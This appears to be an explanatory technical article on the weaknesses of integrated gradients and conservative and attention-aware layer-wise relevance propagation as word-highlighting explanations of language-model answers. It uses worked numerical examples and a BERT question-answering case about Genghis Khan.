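# Integrated Gradients and Contrastive Layer-wise Relevance Propagation as Explanations of Language-Model Answers: Weaknesses When Shown to Users

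## What are these methods, and what does a user want from an explanation?

Integrated gradients (IG) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are methods for explaining a neural network's output. Both score each part of the input for its share in the output. For a language model, the parts are words or pieces of words, which a program can shade by score to show a user. Researchers at Google published IG in 2017. Bach and colleagues designed LRP for image classifiers in 2015, and several groups have since adapted its rules to the networks behind language models. Developers use these scores to look for faults in a model. Researchers have studied this use far more than whether the shading helps an ordinary reader decide if an answer is right.

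One of those studies, *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024), includes an example that shows the difficulty. The question was which title Genghis Khan received posthumously. According to the accompanying passage, his son Ögedei took the title Khagan and extended it to his dead father. The same sentence adds in brackets that Genghis also posthumously became the founder of the Yuan dynasty. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". Below this wrong answer, participants saw the passage again as the "AI explanation", with words selected by a version of LRP highlighted, among them "father (as he was also" and "posthumously declared". Pafla and colleagues remark that such machine-made highlights can look scattered all over the paragraph.

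A participant cannot tell from the screen which of three readings of the highlighting is correct. It could support the answer, since it sits close to the phrase the model returned. It could show a mistake, in which the model matched "posthumous" in the question to the wrong half of the sentence. Or it could be an artefact of the method that reveals little about BERT.

### From words to scores

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its first layer replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token. Its last layer computes logits, which are raw scores for the possible outputs before they are converted into probabilities. In a model that writes text, the possible outputs are all the tokens that could come next. For BERT, as used here, they are the positions in the passage where the answer could begin or end.

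The network has many layers between the embeddings and the logits. In a transformer, the design of BERT and most current language models, these layers mix information between tokens by attention. For each token, the network computes a set of weights over the tokens in the text, then takes a weighted sum of their contents.

The gradient of a logit measures how fast the logit would rise or fall if each number in the input changed very slightly. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that a plain gradient therefore identifies tokens where a small change would affect the logit, rather than explaining the logit the model produced.

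An attribution is meant to explain a model's output by giving each token a score for its share of responsibility. A positive score means the token raised the output, and a negative score means it lowered it. A saliency map shows these scores as highlighting on the text. Integrated Gradients (IG) computes its scores by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline, a reference input that is often all zeros, to the real input. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, using fixed rules to divide it.

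Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced IG in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify the baseline by arguing that people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare it with what would have happened without that cause. The baseline represents the absence of the cause. The choice of baseline affects the scores, so a highlighted word in an IG map is always important compared with a particular blank input, which no user sees.

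### Four things a user may want

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) argues that whether something counts as an explanation depends on what the user already knows and is trying to do. Someone looking at the Genghis Khan item might have at least four different goals, and an attribution suits some of them better than others.

A user's most obvious aim is to find out whether the answer is right. In the interviews behind *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for non-experts, checking the AI's prediction was the first and most basic motive people gave for looking at an explanation. The practitioners interviewed for *Questioning the AI* (2020) reported that explanations matter most when someone has to judge an unfamiliar or unexpected output. An attribution cannot directly meet this aim, because it divides up a logit, a number that the model computes in the same way for true and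 false answers. If a perfect attribution method gave "posthumously declared" a high score, that score would be correct about BERT even though BERT's answer was wrong.

Highlights can help readers check an answer indirectly, by directing them to the relevant part of the passage. Pafla and colleagues expected highlighting to help people notice the features they needed for verification. Their passages came from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions whose answers all lie in the text. But readers would then be verifying the answer against the passage, so any highlight near the right sentence would serve, whether or not it had anything to do with the model's workings. A highlight near the wrong clause may keep them from looking further. Pafla and colleagues state their first goal as explaining "why the answer to a question is correct", but no such explanation exists for the Yuan dynasty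 answer.

A user may instead want to know which text the model used. Attributions are built to answer this question, and a good one could in principle do so. But Sundararajan and colleagues concede that when a map looks odd, it is hard to tell whether the model or the attribution method is misbehaving. The participant facing the Genghis Khan item has exactly this problem. A score per token also leaves out how tokens interact. If BERT did match the question's "posthumously" with the later one in the passage, the match between the two words mattered, and highlighting each word separately does not show that they belong together. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, discusses the same gap for fact-checking, where the verdict may depend on the link between a name in a claim and the same name in the evidence.

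A language model can draw on the text it is given or on what it learned in training, and a user who asks "which text did it use?" often wants to know whether it used the supplied text at all. In Sun's tests, token highlights that did well on standard measures of how accurately they reflect the model were not necessarily good indicators of whether it had used the supplied text.

Users may also want to know why the model gave this answer and not another, and people tend to ask for explanations in this form. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) illustrates it with a model that has to say how a family will travel and picks "by train". A reader wants to know why it picked "by train" and not "on foot", and the mention of a train station answers that. For Genghis Khan, the natural question is why the model chose the founding of a dynasty over "Khagan". Ordinary IG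 and LRP do not address this question because they explain the score of one output on its own. A word may raise the scores of both candidates equally and get a bright highlight, yet have no bearing on the choice between them. The remedy is to attribute the difference between the two scores, which both methods allow.

The last aim is to decide how far to trust the system. One *EUCA* participant wanted to know what a self-driving car was "thinking" before getting into it, and a designer in *Questioning the AI* spoke of medical users calibrating their trust over time. A single saliency map covers only one answer, so it cannot help much with this, but a series of maps might. A reader who repeatedly saw BERT favour phrases that merely echo the question could learn to discount such answers. Sundararajan and colleagues similarly suggested that attributions could help a doctor understand a model's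 weaknesses and compensate for them. Users can learn this only if the maps are accurate and they see enough of them, with some way to find out which answers were wrong.

The second goal of Pafla and colleagues was to *increase* trust and satisfaction, because they believed good explanations should enable both. Calibrating trust is a different goal, since an explanation that does this well should lower trust in a system that is often wrong.

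People ask for more than these four things. Other *EUCA* participants cared more about changing the prediction than about the prediction itself, such as one who wanted to know how to lower a predicted risk of diabetes. An attribution does not show how to do that either, because it only scores what raised the output.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and reliance

Researchers commonly judge explanations by two standards, faithfulness and plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the definitions that most later work follows. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. A common test of a saliency map's plausibility is how much it overlaps with the words a person would have highlighted.

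An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, and vice versa. If BERT did rely on scattered words and punctuation, a faithful map will highlight them, and readers will dislike it. A neat highlight over the sentence about Ögedei would look much more sensible but might describe nothing that happened in the network. The 2020 paper describes a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case. That seems right for users, because such an explanation gives them a reason to believe the answer that is unrelated to how the model produced it.

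Plausibility is easy to measure, because one can ask people. Faithfulness is not, because nobody has an independent record of a model's reasoning to compare the map with. Researchers fall back on interventions, and the simplest is the leave-one-out score: delete or mask one token, run the model again, and see how far the output changes. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, write it as

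LOO_i = f(x) − f(x without token i),

where f(x) is the model's output for the full input x. In the Genghis Khan passage one could delete the second "posthumously" and check whether the logit for an answer beginning at "founder" drops. If the word had a bright highlight and its removal changes nothing, there is some reason to doubt the highlight.

Leave-one-out scores need one run of the model per token, well over a hundred for a passage of this length, so methods that need less computation, such as LRP, are attractive as approximations. But leave-one-out is an imperfect standard for judging other methods. Deleting a word can leave text unlike the model's training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. The scores also don't divide up the output, as an attribution is supposed to. You et al. give the example of a function that multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. Setting any one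 of the numbers to zero reduces the output to zero, so each number gets a leave-one-out score of 24, and the three scores add up to 72. A method whose scores must sum to 24 has to disagree with leave-one-out here, which does not by itself show that the method is wrong.

Neither standard covers what people will do with an explanation. Sun treats that as a separate property called utility, which is whether the explanation helps someone reach a goal, such as making a more accurate decision. For the first of the four aims, the most important failure is over-reliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Participants in the 2024 experiment judged whether each AI answer was correct and supplied the right one if they thought it wasn't. Anyone who chose "yes" for the Yuan dynasty over-relied on BERT. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations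 within a chatbot's written responses made people rely more on both its correct and incorrect answers, while links to sources reduced reliance on the incorrect ones. Those explanations were prose, so the finding may not apply to highlights, but it does show that greater reliance on a system is not evidence that an explanation worked.

### Conservative LRP is not contrastive LRP

The highlighting in the Genghis Khan item came from a method that Pafla and colleagues abbreviate to "con-LRP". The "con" stands for *conservative*, but readers can easily mistake it for *contrastive*. Contrastive LRP is a different method.

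"Conservative" is meant here as in "conservation of energy". In LRP, each layer should pass all the relevance it receives to the layer below, so that the scores of the input tokens add up to the output score. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) showed in *XAI for Transformers* that a simple gradient-based way of passing relevance back breaks this rule in two components of the transformer, the attention mechanism and the layers that rescale activations to a standard size. They restored conservation by treating the attention weights and the rescaling factors as constants while computing the explanation. Other papers call the result CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. A later version, *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), also passes relevance through the attention weights. These versions differ only in how they pass relevance back through the network.

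"Contrastive" refers to the choice of output from which relevance is propagated. The name contrastive LRP comes from Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, who worked on image classifiers. They found that LRP produced almost the same map whichever class they chose to explain, so they computed one map for a class such as "zebra" and another for "not zebra", and subtracted the second from the first. For language models, Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, compare a target, the token the model predicted, with a foil, an alternative token. Given "Can you stop the dog from", a model predicts "barking". An ordinary attribution tends to give most of the credit to "from", the word just before the gap, which explains why a verb in "-ing" follows but not why the verb is "barking".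 When the foil is "crying", "dog" stands out. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) defines a token's contrastive score as its contribution to the difference between the target's logit and the foil's.

The propagation rules and the starting point are separate choices, so any set of rules can be combined with a contrastive starting point. Arras and colleagues explained the difference between the logits of two verb forms, once with the rules of Ali and colleagues and once with those of AttnLRP. The first combination is both conservative and contrastive. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied AttnLRP to the difference between a wrong token and a right one in failures of more recent models. The resulting maps were informative in some cases but not all.

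Pafla and colleagues used the conservative rules and started from the answer BERT gave, with no foil. Their map of the Genghis Khan passage therefore concerns why "Founder of the Yuan dynasty" scored as high as it did, not why "Khagan" scored lower. The experiment did not test any saliency map that could have shown participants why "Khagan" scored lower.

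## How do integrated gradients score words, and what do the scores depend on?

IG takes the difference between the model's output for the real text and its output for the baseline, and divides it among the words. Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of the i-th number in the input as

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα

where F is the model's output, x is the real input and x′ is the baseline. The number α marks a position on the straight line between them, with the baseline at α = 0 and the real input at α = 1. The integral is the average gradient along that line. Multiplying it by the distance that x_i travels turns a rate of change into an amount of change.

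In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. For BERT's answer about Genghis Khan, the calculation would run like this:

1. Choose an output to explain, such as the logit for an answer beginning at "founder", and a baseline, such as a row of zeros for every token.
2. Take m evenly spaced points on the line from the baseline to the real embeddings. At the halfway point, every number in every embedding has half its real value.
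3. Run the model at each point and compute the gradient of the logit with respect to every number.
4. Average the gradients over the m points and multiply each average by the difference between the real number and the baseline number.
5. Add up the results within each token. The large version of BERT represents a token by 1,024 numbers, so 1,024 small scores become one score for "posthumously".

### The axioms behind the method

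A gradient taken only at the real input can miss that input's effect on the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets a score of 0, although moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. IG multiplies this average by the distance of 2 and gives x a score of 1.

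This example concerns an axiom called sensitivity. If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ too, that feature must get a non-zero score. A companion axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that the output never depends on. IG satisfies both, along with three others:

- Completeness: the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). If a logit is 8 for the real passage and 1 for the baseline, the scores of all the tokens sum to 7.
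- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of outputs are the same weighted sum of the separate scores. Pafla and colleagues averaged one map for the start of BERT's answer and one for its end, and linearity means that the result is also the map of the average of the two logits.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same scores, however differently their designers built them. LRP lacks this property.

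These guarantees made IG attractive at a time when nobody had a reliable way to test attributions by experiment. IG was also easy to adopt because it needs no changes to the network and uses only gradients, which every deep-learning library computes.

The straight line is one of many paths that satisfy the axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues use a theorem from the economics of cost sharing to show that the methods that always satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the zero-score axiom are those that integrate gradients along some path. They then add a symmetry condition, that two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values should get equal scores. The straight line is the only single path that always meets this condition, but averaging over several paths also meets it and gives different scores. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at (1, 3) with a baseline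 of (0, 0), IG credits x₁ with the whole output, while an average over the orders in which the inputs could change gives each of them ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective".

### One function, three baselines

These axioms hold for any baseline, but the choice of baseline can change the scores a great deal. For example, the function f = x₁·x₂ has an output of 6 at the input (2, 3). Its gradient is x₂ with respect to x₁, and x₁ with respect to x₂.

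From the baseline (0, 0), x₂ rises from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5 along the way. x₁ rises by 2, so its score is 2 × 1.5 = 3. x₁ averages 1 and x₂ rises by 3, so x₂ also scores 3 × 1 = 3. From the baseline (1, 0), x₂ still averages 1.5, but x₁ rises by only 1, so x₁ scores 1 × 1.5 = 1.5. x₁ now averages 1.5, so x₂ scores 3 × 1.5 = 4.5.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
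|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Completeness does not distinguish between these rows, because every sum is 6. Nor does the usual practical advice to pick a baseline where the output is near zero. Yet a reader shown these scores as highlights would conclude that the inputs mattered equally, that x₂ mattered three times as much as x₁, or that only x₁ mattered, depending on the row. Sundararajan and colleagues also ask that a baseline convey "a complete absence of signal", which would favour (0, 0) here, but it is hard to decide what counts as absence in text.

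### Text has no natural blank

For images, the baseline can be a black image, which is a valid input that shows nothing. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all-zero embeddings, though they admit that this is not a valid text. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so an embedding of zero represents a word with no importance. Pafla and colleagues used zeros for their IG maps, following an existing software package. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) also used zeros to look for the words that lead Microsoft's Phi-3 models to classify a prompt as a test.

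Other researchers use a token from the model's vocabulary as the baseline, often the padding token that fills short texts up to a fixed length. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) replaces the user's words with padding and leaves the surrounding template unchanged. *AxBench* (2025) uses a single space. BERT also has a mask token, which replaces hidden words during training while the model learns to predict them.

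Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argued for using the mask token as the baseline because training does not shape the padding embedding, which could therefore lie close to a real word by chance, whereas the mask has stood in for words of every kind. IG did much better with the mask than with padding on removal tests, which remove the top-scoring words and measure the change in the output. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, measured a model's output on inputs made up entirely of padding or mask tokens. With 100 tokens, the output was 1.12 for padding and 0.07 for the mask. With one token, it was about 1.4 for both, so neither was neutral for very short texts.

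Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, got a different ranking with a version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, that scores how goal-directed a text is. Of the four baselines they tested, the mask gave the most accurate integral but did worst on removal tests, by a small but consistent margin. They chose zeros as their baseline. Enguehard also tested RoBERTa models, trained to judge sentiment, so the architecture alone does not explain the conflict. The best baseline may differ between fine-tuned models.

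Models that write text from left to right, as most current chatbots do, generally have no mask token or other input trained to represent missing information, and zeros and padding are unfamiliar inputs to them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by using a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens at every position, so its mask embedding comes to represent missing information.

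*FRInGe* (2026) defines the baseline as the state in which the model's predictions are spread as evenly as possible over the outputs, rather than as a blank text. It also surveys methods that average IG over many baselines, which reduces the influence of any single one. Both approaches still require a choice about what the baseline represents. Predictions can be evenly spread because the evidence conflicts or because there is none, and an average over baselines depends on which ones are included.

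### The points in between

IG also runs the model on inputs partway between the blank and the real text, such as embeddings at 40 per cent strength, which are not words. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, give the example of "good" in "the movie was good!", where points on the line from the padding token to "good" may lie far from every word in the vocabulary. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its gradients there may be a poor guide to how it handles real sentences.

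*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) examined which words raised LLaMA-3.2 1B's logit for calling a person "liberal". The gradient at the real input highlighted "Columbia", but IG with a zero baseline gave much of the attribution to words near the start of the text. At α ≈ 0.01 on the path, where the input is almost empty, the gradient was concentrated on the earliest positions and fell roughly exponentially at later ones. Liu and colleagues attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of transformers to put large attention weights on the first tokens regardless of what they are. The gradients were also large there, so this part of the path dominated the total. Further along the path, the highest values often fell on function words such as "and".

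Their comparison differs from standard IG by using the length of each token's vector of scores instead of its signed sum, so positive and negative parts could not cancel. That may exaggerate some scores, but it does not explain the pattern in the gradients. IG also outperformed all the rival methods on one of their removal tests, so the damage seems to vary with the model and the task.

The output may also barely change along most of the path. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that this can weaken the scores of important features. Completeness doesn't prevent this, because the scores' total depends only on the two ends of the path. If most of the change happens among near-empty inputs, the scores will still add up correctly, but they will describe how the model responds to those inputs.

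Some researchers adjust the calculation until the maps look better. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) holds the attention weights at their real-input values throughout the path because this gave more plausible attributions. The scores still tended to concentrate on the most recent token, and the paper advises caution in reading them. Plausibility is a weak reason to choose a setting when the aim is to find out what the model did.

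The scores also depend on the number of steps, though this is easier to check. In the x₁·x₂ example with a baseline of (0, 0), the step-by-step sum with m steps is 6 × (1 + 1/m) instead of 6. One step gives 12, ten steps give 6.6 and 300 steps give 6.02. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the scores within 5 per cent of the difference in outputs, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because its output curved sharply. They advise developers to compare the two totals and add steps if they disagree. *Decomposing Representation Space* used 10 steps, while Aghababaei and colleagues tried up to 1,000 and settled on 300 because they saw little improvement beyond that.

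This check detects when the integral is poorly approximated, but it doesn't detect a bad path. When Enguehard raised the number of steps from 50 to 250, the discrepancy in the sum fell from 0.304 to 0.055, but the results on removal tests hardly changed.

Arras and colleagues left IG out of their comparison of attribution methods partly for these reasons. In ordinary use nobody knows the right attribution, so developers have no reference for tuning the baseline or the number of steps. Users who see the highlights do not normally learn these settings. The Genghis Khan screen from Pafla and colleagues, for example, included no technical details about its LRP map. If a similar screen showed an IG map, participants could not know that IG had compared the passage with rows of zeros. Even if they knew, they could hardly work out which highlights would change under another baseline.

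### Repairs to the path

Sanyal and Ren's Discretized IG replaces the straight line with a route that stays near real words. Starting from the input word, it picks a neighbouring word in the vocabulary, adjusts that word's numbers so that each one moves steadily towards the baseline, and repeats. The sum approximates the integral only if the numbers move steadily, but the adjustment pulls the points away from real words again. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the average distance to the nearest word fell by only about a third on film-review sentences, from 0.344 to 0.227. Adding steps makes the route longer instead of finer, which worsens the approximation unless the program inserts extra points between the existing ones.

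Enguehard later found that plain IG with a mask baseline beat Discretized IG on nearly all the same removal tests, which suggests that the path's distance from real words mattered less than the choice of baseline. Enguehard objected that IG changes all the words at once, so even a path made of real words can pass through a sentence with a different meaning. Sequential IG therefore moves one word at a time from the mask to its real embedding, keeping every other word fixed.

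Sequential IG loses overall completeness. In the x₁·x₂ example, with zero as the blank, each input scores 6, so the total is 12, twice the output. Enguehard's equation for a single word also implies that, before the final rescaling, a word's score equals the output for the full text minus the output with that word masked. The path therefore seems redundant, because a program can compute this leave-one-out score without gradients. Sequential IG is also slow. Aghababaei and colleagues measured 4.7 seconds per short text, against 0.45 for ordinary IG, with no consistent gain in accuracy.

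Uniform Discretized IG, the method of Sinha Roy and Kundu, also uses paths near real words but keeps them close to the straight line. It looks for a suitable word near each of several evenly spaced points on the line, then adjusts that word's numbers as Discretized IG does. Sinha Roy and Kundu tested it on a BERT model answering SQuAD questions, the kind of task that Pafla and colleagues gave their participants. The median discrepancy in the sum was 19 per cent for the start of the answer and 20 per cent for the end, about half that of Discretized IG but far above the usual 5 per cent.

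Uniform Discretized IG beat both older methods on most removal tests, but it changed both the path and the baseline. On the film-review sentences, Sinha Roy and Kundu's figures for ordinary IG match those Sanyal and Ren got with a padding baseline. On the DistilBERT version of that test, Enguehard's ordinary IG with a mask baseline did better than Uniform Discretized IG. Comparisons across papers are rough, but much of the improvement may come from using a mask as the baseline.

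More recent methods use the model's gradients to shape the path. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) bends the path around regions with high gradients, which makes the scores less sensitive to the baseline. In a demonstration with two input features, ordinary IG gave different scores to points that should have scored the same, and the bent path corrected this. Guided IG, an earlier method, moves the features with small gradients first. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, it keeps completeness but loses symmetry, so two words with identical roles could get different highlights. A path that avoids steep gradients may also stray from real text.

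*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews another group of methods, which train a generative model on the data and restrict the path to inputs that this model could produce. Much of that work concerns images. Sanyal and Ren considered learning such paths for text but dropped the idea as too difficult.

*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) goes further in genetics, building the path from the genotypes of people in the study. It points out that Discretized IG can give every position a valid value and still produce a combination that nobody has. Enguehard's complaint about sentences is similar. The remedy suits genotypes because many people have values at the same positions. There is no comparable set of real texts that leads step by step from a blank page to a particular passage about Genghis Khan.

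## How does layer-wise relevance propagation score words, and why do its versions disagree?

LRP does not use the blank input or the half-strength sentences that IG depends on. It treats the answer's logit for the real text as a quantity of "relevance" and divides it up. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted the original rules for this division to the transformer, but only to rank attention heads (the parallel copies of the attention mechanism within a layer), so it did not score words. Later versions do score words, but they use different rules and can highlight different words for the same model and text.

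### Dividing relevance in a linear layer

Conservation applies to every layer of the network, whereas IG's completeness axiom constrains only the final scores.

Much of a transformer's arithmetic is linear: a neuron multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For these steps LRP uses the epsilon rule, which gives each input a share in proportion to what it contributed:

R_i = Σ_j [x_i w_ij / (z_j + ε)] × R_j

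Here x_i is an input, w_ij is the weight connecting it to neuron j, z_j is the neuron's output, and R_j is the relevance passed to the neuron from the layer above.

For example, suppose a neuron computes z = 3x₁ − x₂ and both inputs are 2. The inputs contribute 6 and −2, so z is 4. If the neuron receives 4 units of relevance from later layers, x₁ gets 6 and x₂ gets −2. If it receives only 2 units, because those layers made less use of it, the shares halve to 3 and −1. An input that feeds several neurons gets the sum of its shares from all of them.

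The small number ε has the same sign as z and prevents division by zero. It matters most when the contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 6 and −5.9, the output is 0.1, and one unit of relevance is split into shares of 60 and −59. Setting ε to 0.1 would halve these to 30 and −29.5, but they would then add up to only 0.5. Developers therefore keep ε far smaller than the outputs and accept some very large scores with opposite signs.

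Many neurons also add a constant, called a bias. If the neuron above computed 3x₁ − x₂ + 1, its output would be 5, and 1 of the 5 units of relevance would go to the bias. Bach and colleagues treated a bias as an additional neuron, which keeps the total relevance the same, but no word on the screen corresponds to that neuron. Arras and colleagues point out that the token scores add up to the logit exactly only if every bias in the model is zero.

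### Why transformers need more rules

Layer-wise relevance propagation handles activation functions easily, but attention and normalisation are harder. An activation function applies a nonlinear transformation to a single neuron's output. It has one input and one output, so the input gets all the relevance.

For each token, an attention head computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query by another token's key to get a matching score. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. The head then multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results. For example, if two tokens have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and their values are the single numbers 8 and 4, the head's output is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7.

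The epsilon rule assumes fixed weights, but the model computes new attention weights for each text. Suppose an attention weight of 0.75 multiplies a value of 8 to give 6. One could treat the weight as fixed and assign all 6 units of relevance to the value, or treat the value as fixed and assign all 6 to the weight. Doing both would assign 12 units when only 6 arrived. Softmax adds another complication because, even when all its inputs are zero, it gives each of N tokens a weight of 1/N.

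Normalisation layers rescale a token's numbers to a standard size. Ali and colleagues examined these layers using Gradient × Input, which multiplies each input by its gradient and matches the epsilon rule in linear layers when ε is zero. The sum of these products measures how the output would respond if all the inputs grew by the same small percentage. A normalisation layer cancels almost all of that growth, so almost no relevance passes through. With a variance of 1 and the usual stabilising constant of one millionth, only about a millionth of the relevance passes through.

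Ali and colleagues found that total relevance changes as it passes through an attention head, by an amount that depends on how the matching scores vary with the tokens' contents. The scores usually do vary with the contents, because the model computes them from those contents. As a result, some heads count for too much in the final map and others for too little.

### Conservative LRP

Ali and colleagues propose holding the attention weights and the normalisation factors constant. Attention and normalisation then become linear, and the epsilon rule applies to them. In the two-token example, the values get relevance scores of 6 and 1, which add up to the output of 7.

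The method is easy to program. A developer marks the attention weights and normalisation factors as constants in the model's code, then runs Gradient × Input. The altered model gives the same answers as the original, but its gradients leave out any effect a word has by changing the attention weights.

No relevance therefore reaches the queries and keys. A token gets credit for the content it passes on through its value, but not for attracting attention to itself or directing another token's attention. If "posthumously" in the Genghis Khan question directed BERT's attention to the wrong half of the sentence, the map that Pafla and colleagues showed gives the word no score for doing so.

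### AttnLRP

AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, keeps the rule for normalisation but also passes relevance through the attention weights. When two numbers are multiplied, it gives half the relevance to each, whatever their sizes. In the two-token example, the values get 3 and 0.5, and so do the attention weights.

One justification for the equal split comes from Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The product is zero if either factor is zero, so the method gives both factors equal shares.

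The relevance on the attention weights must then pass back through softmax to the matching scores. AttnLRP approximates softmax by a straight-line function with the same slope at the actual input, which leads to the rule

R_i = x_i × (R′_i − s_i × Σ_j R′_j)

where x_i is a matching score, s_i is the resulting attention weight, and R′_i is the relevance on that weight. Matching scores of about 1.10 and 0 produce the weights 0.75 and 0.25. The first score therefore gets 1.10 × (3 − 0.75 × 3.5) ≈ 0.41, and the second gets 0 because it is itself 0. The product rule then divides the 0.41 equally between the query and the key behind the first score.

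| Version | First value | Second value | Queries and keys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative LRP | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| AttnLRP | 3 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 3.91 |

### Does the softmax rule conserve relevance?

In this example, 3.5 units enter the softmax step and only 0.41 come out. Yet You and colleagues write that AttnLRP's rules conserve relevance locally, while Arras and colleagues write that the softmax rule does not. The formula supports Arras and colleagues. Summing it over all tokens gives

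Σ_i R_i = Σ_i R′_i × (x_i − x̄)

where x̄ is the average of the matching scores, weighted by attention. This equals the incoming relevance only by coincidence. If all the matching scores are equal, it is zero.

Achtibat and colleagues accept that some relevance does not reach the inputs. They assign it to a hidden bias and, following Bach and colleagues, regard it as preserved. The two descriptions are compatible if the bias counts as a recipient, but they differ for someone looking at highlighted words, because part of the logit is not assigned to any word.

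The argument for a hidden bias is that softmax has a default output of 1/N, which no token caused. But the bias in AttnLRP also absorbs the error of the straight-line approximation, which can be much larger than the default. If two matching scores are 5 and 0, the first token gets an attention weight of 0.993. The default would account for 0.5 of that. AttnLRP's approximation assigns only 0.033 to the matching scores and 0.96 to the bias, because softmax is nearly flat there. So when a head concentrates on one token, the query and key that caused this get almost no credit. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge this flattening and note that within attention the value still carries its half of the relevance backwards.

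You et al. suspect a related error when the matching scores are large but similar. The weights are then nearly equal, and the slopes give little information about any one token, even though removing a token could change the output a lot.

Earlier versions of LRP avoided a hidden bias by forcing all the relevance onto the inputs. This can assign relevance to an input of zero, so the next application of the epsilon rule divides by a number close to zero. Achtibat and colleagues demonstrate this with LLaMA 2-7B, a language model from Meta, completing a sentence about how high an expedition climbed on Everest in 1922. With either of two such rules, scores ranged from about −10¹⁵ to 10¹⁵ and the map of scores resembled random noise. With AttnLRP or conservative LRP, scores stayed between −4 and 4.

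The two maps still differed. AttnLRP gave its highest score to the correct figure in the passage. Conservative LRP concentrated on the marker that opens the text, and also highlighted words such as "Context" and "attracts". A reader would probably prefer the AttnLRP map, but that shows only that it is more plausible. Tests of faithfulness give mixed results. You and colleagues found that conservative LRP agreed more closely with leave-one-out scores, while Arras and colleagues found that AttnLRP was better at identifying the subject of a verb in some of the models they tested.

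### One function, two sets of scores

The rule for products creates another problem, which You and colleagues demonstrate with the function y = x₁·x₂·x₃ at the input (2, 3, 4). The output is 24 regardless of how the factors are grouped.

If a program computes (x₁·x₂)·x₃, the last step multiplies 6 by 4 to get 24. LRP splits the 24 equally, giving 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁·x₂, which then splits into 6 for x₁ and 6 for x₂. If the program computes x₁·(x₂·x₃) instead, x₁ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. Achtibat and colleagues also state their rule for any number of factors, and applying it to all three at once gives each factor 8.

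| Order of multiplication | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁·x₂)·x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x₁·(x₂·x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| All three in one step | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Every row conserves relevance exactly, so checking the total cannot reveal the problem. IG satisfies implementation invariance. With a baseline of zeros, it gives 8 to each input in every case.

A standard transformer cannot regroup its multiplications in this way because it applies softmax to the matching scores before multiplying them by the values. Some newer designs, called linear attention, omit softmax. You et al. confirmed in a small linear-attention network that the order of multiplication changes the relevance scores. They suggest, but do not prove, that standard attention has the same weakness.

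In standard attention, the equal split still gives half of the relevance that arrives at a head to the values and half to the attention weights. The division is the same whether the attention weights decided the answer for a given text or hardly mattered.

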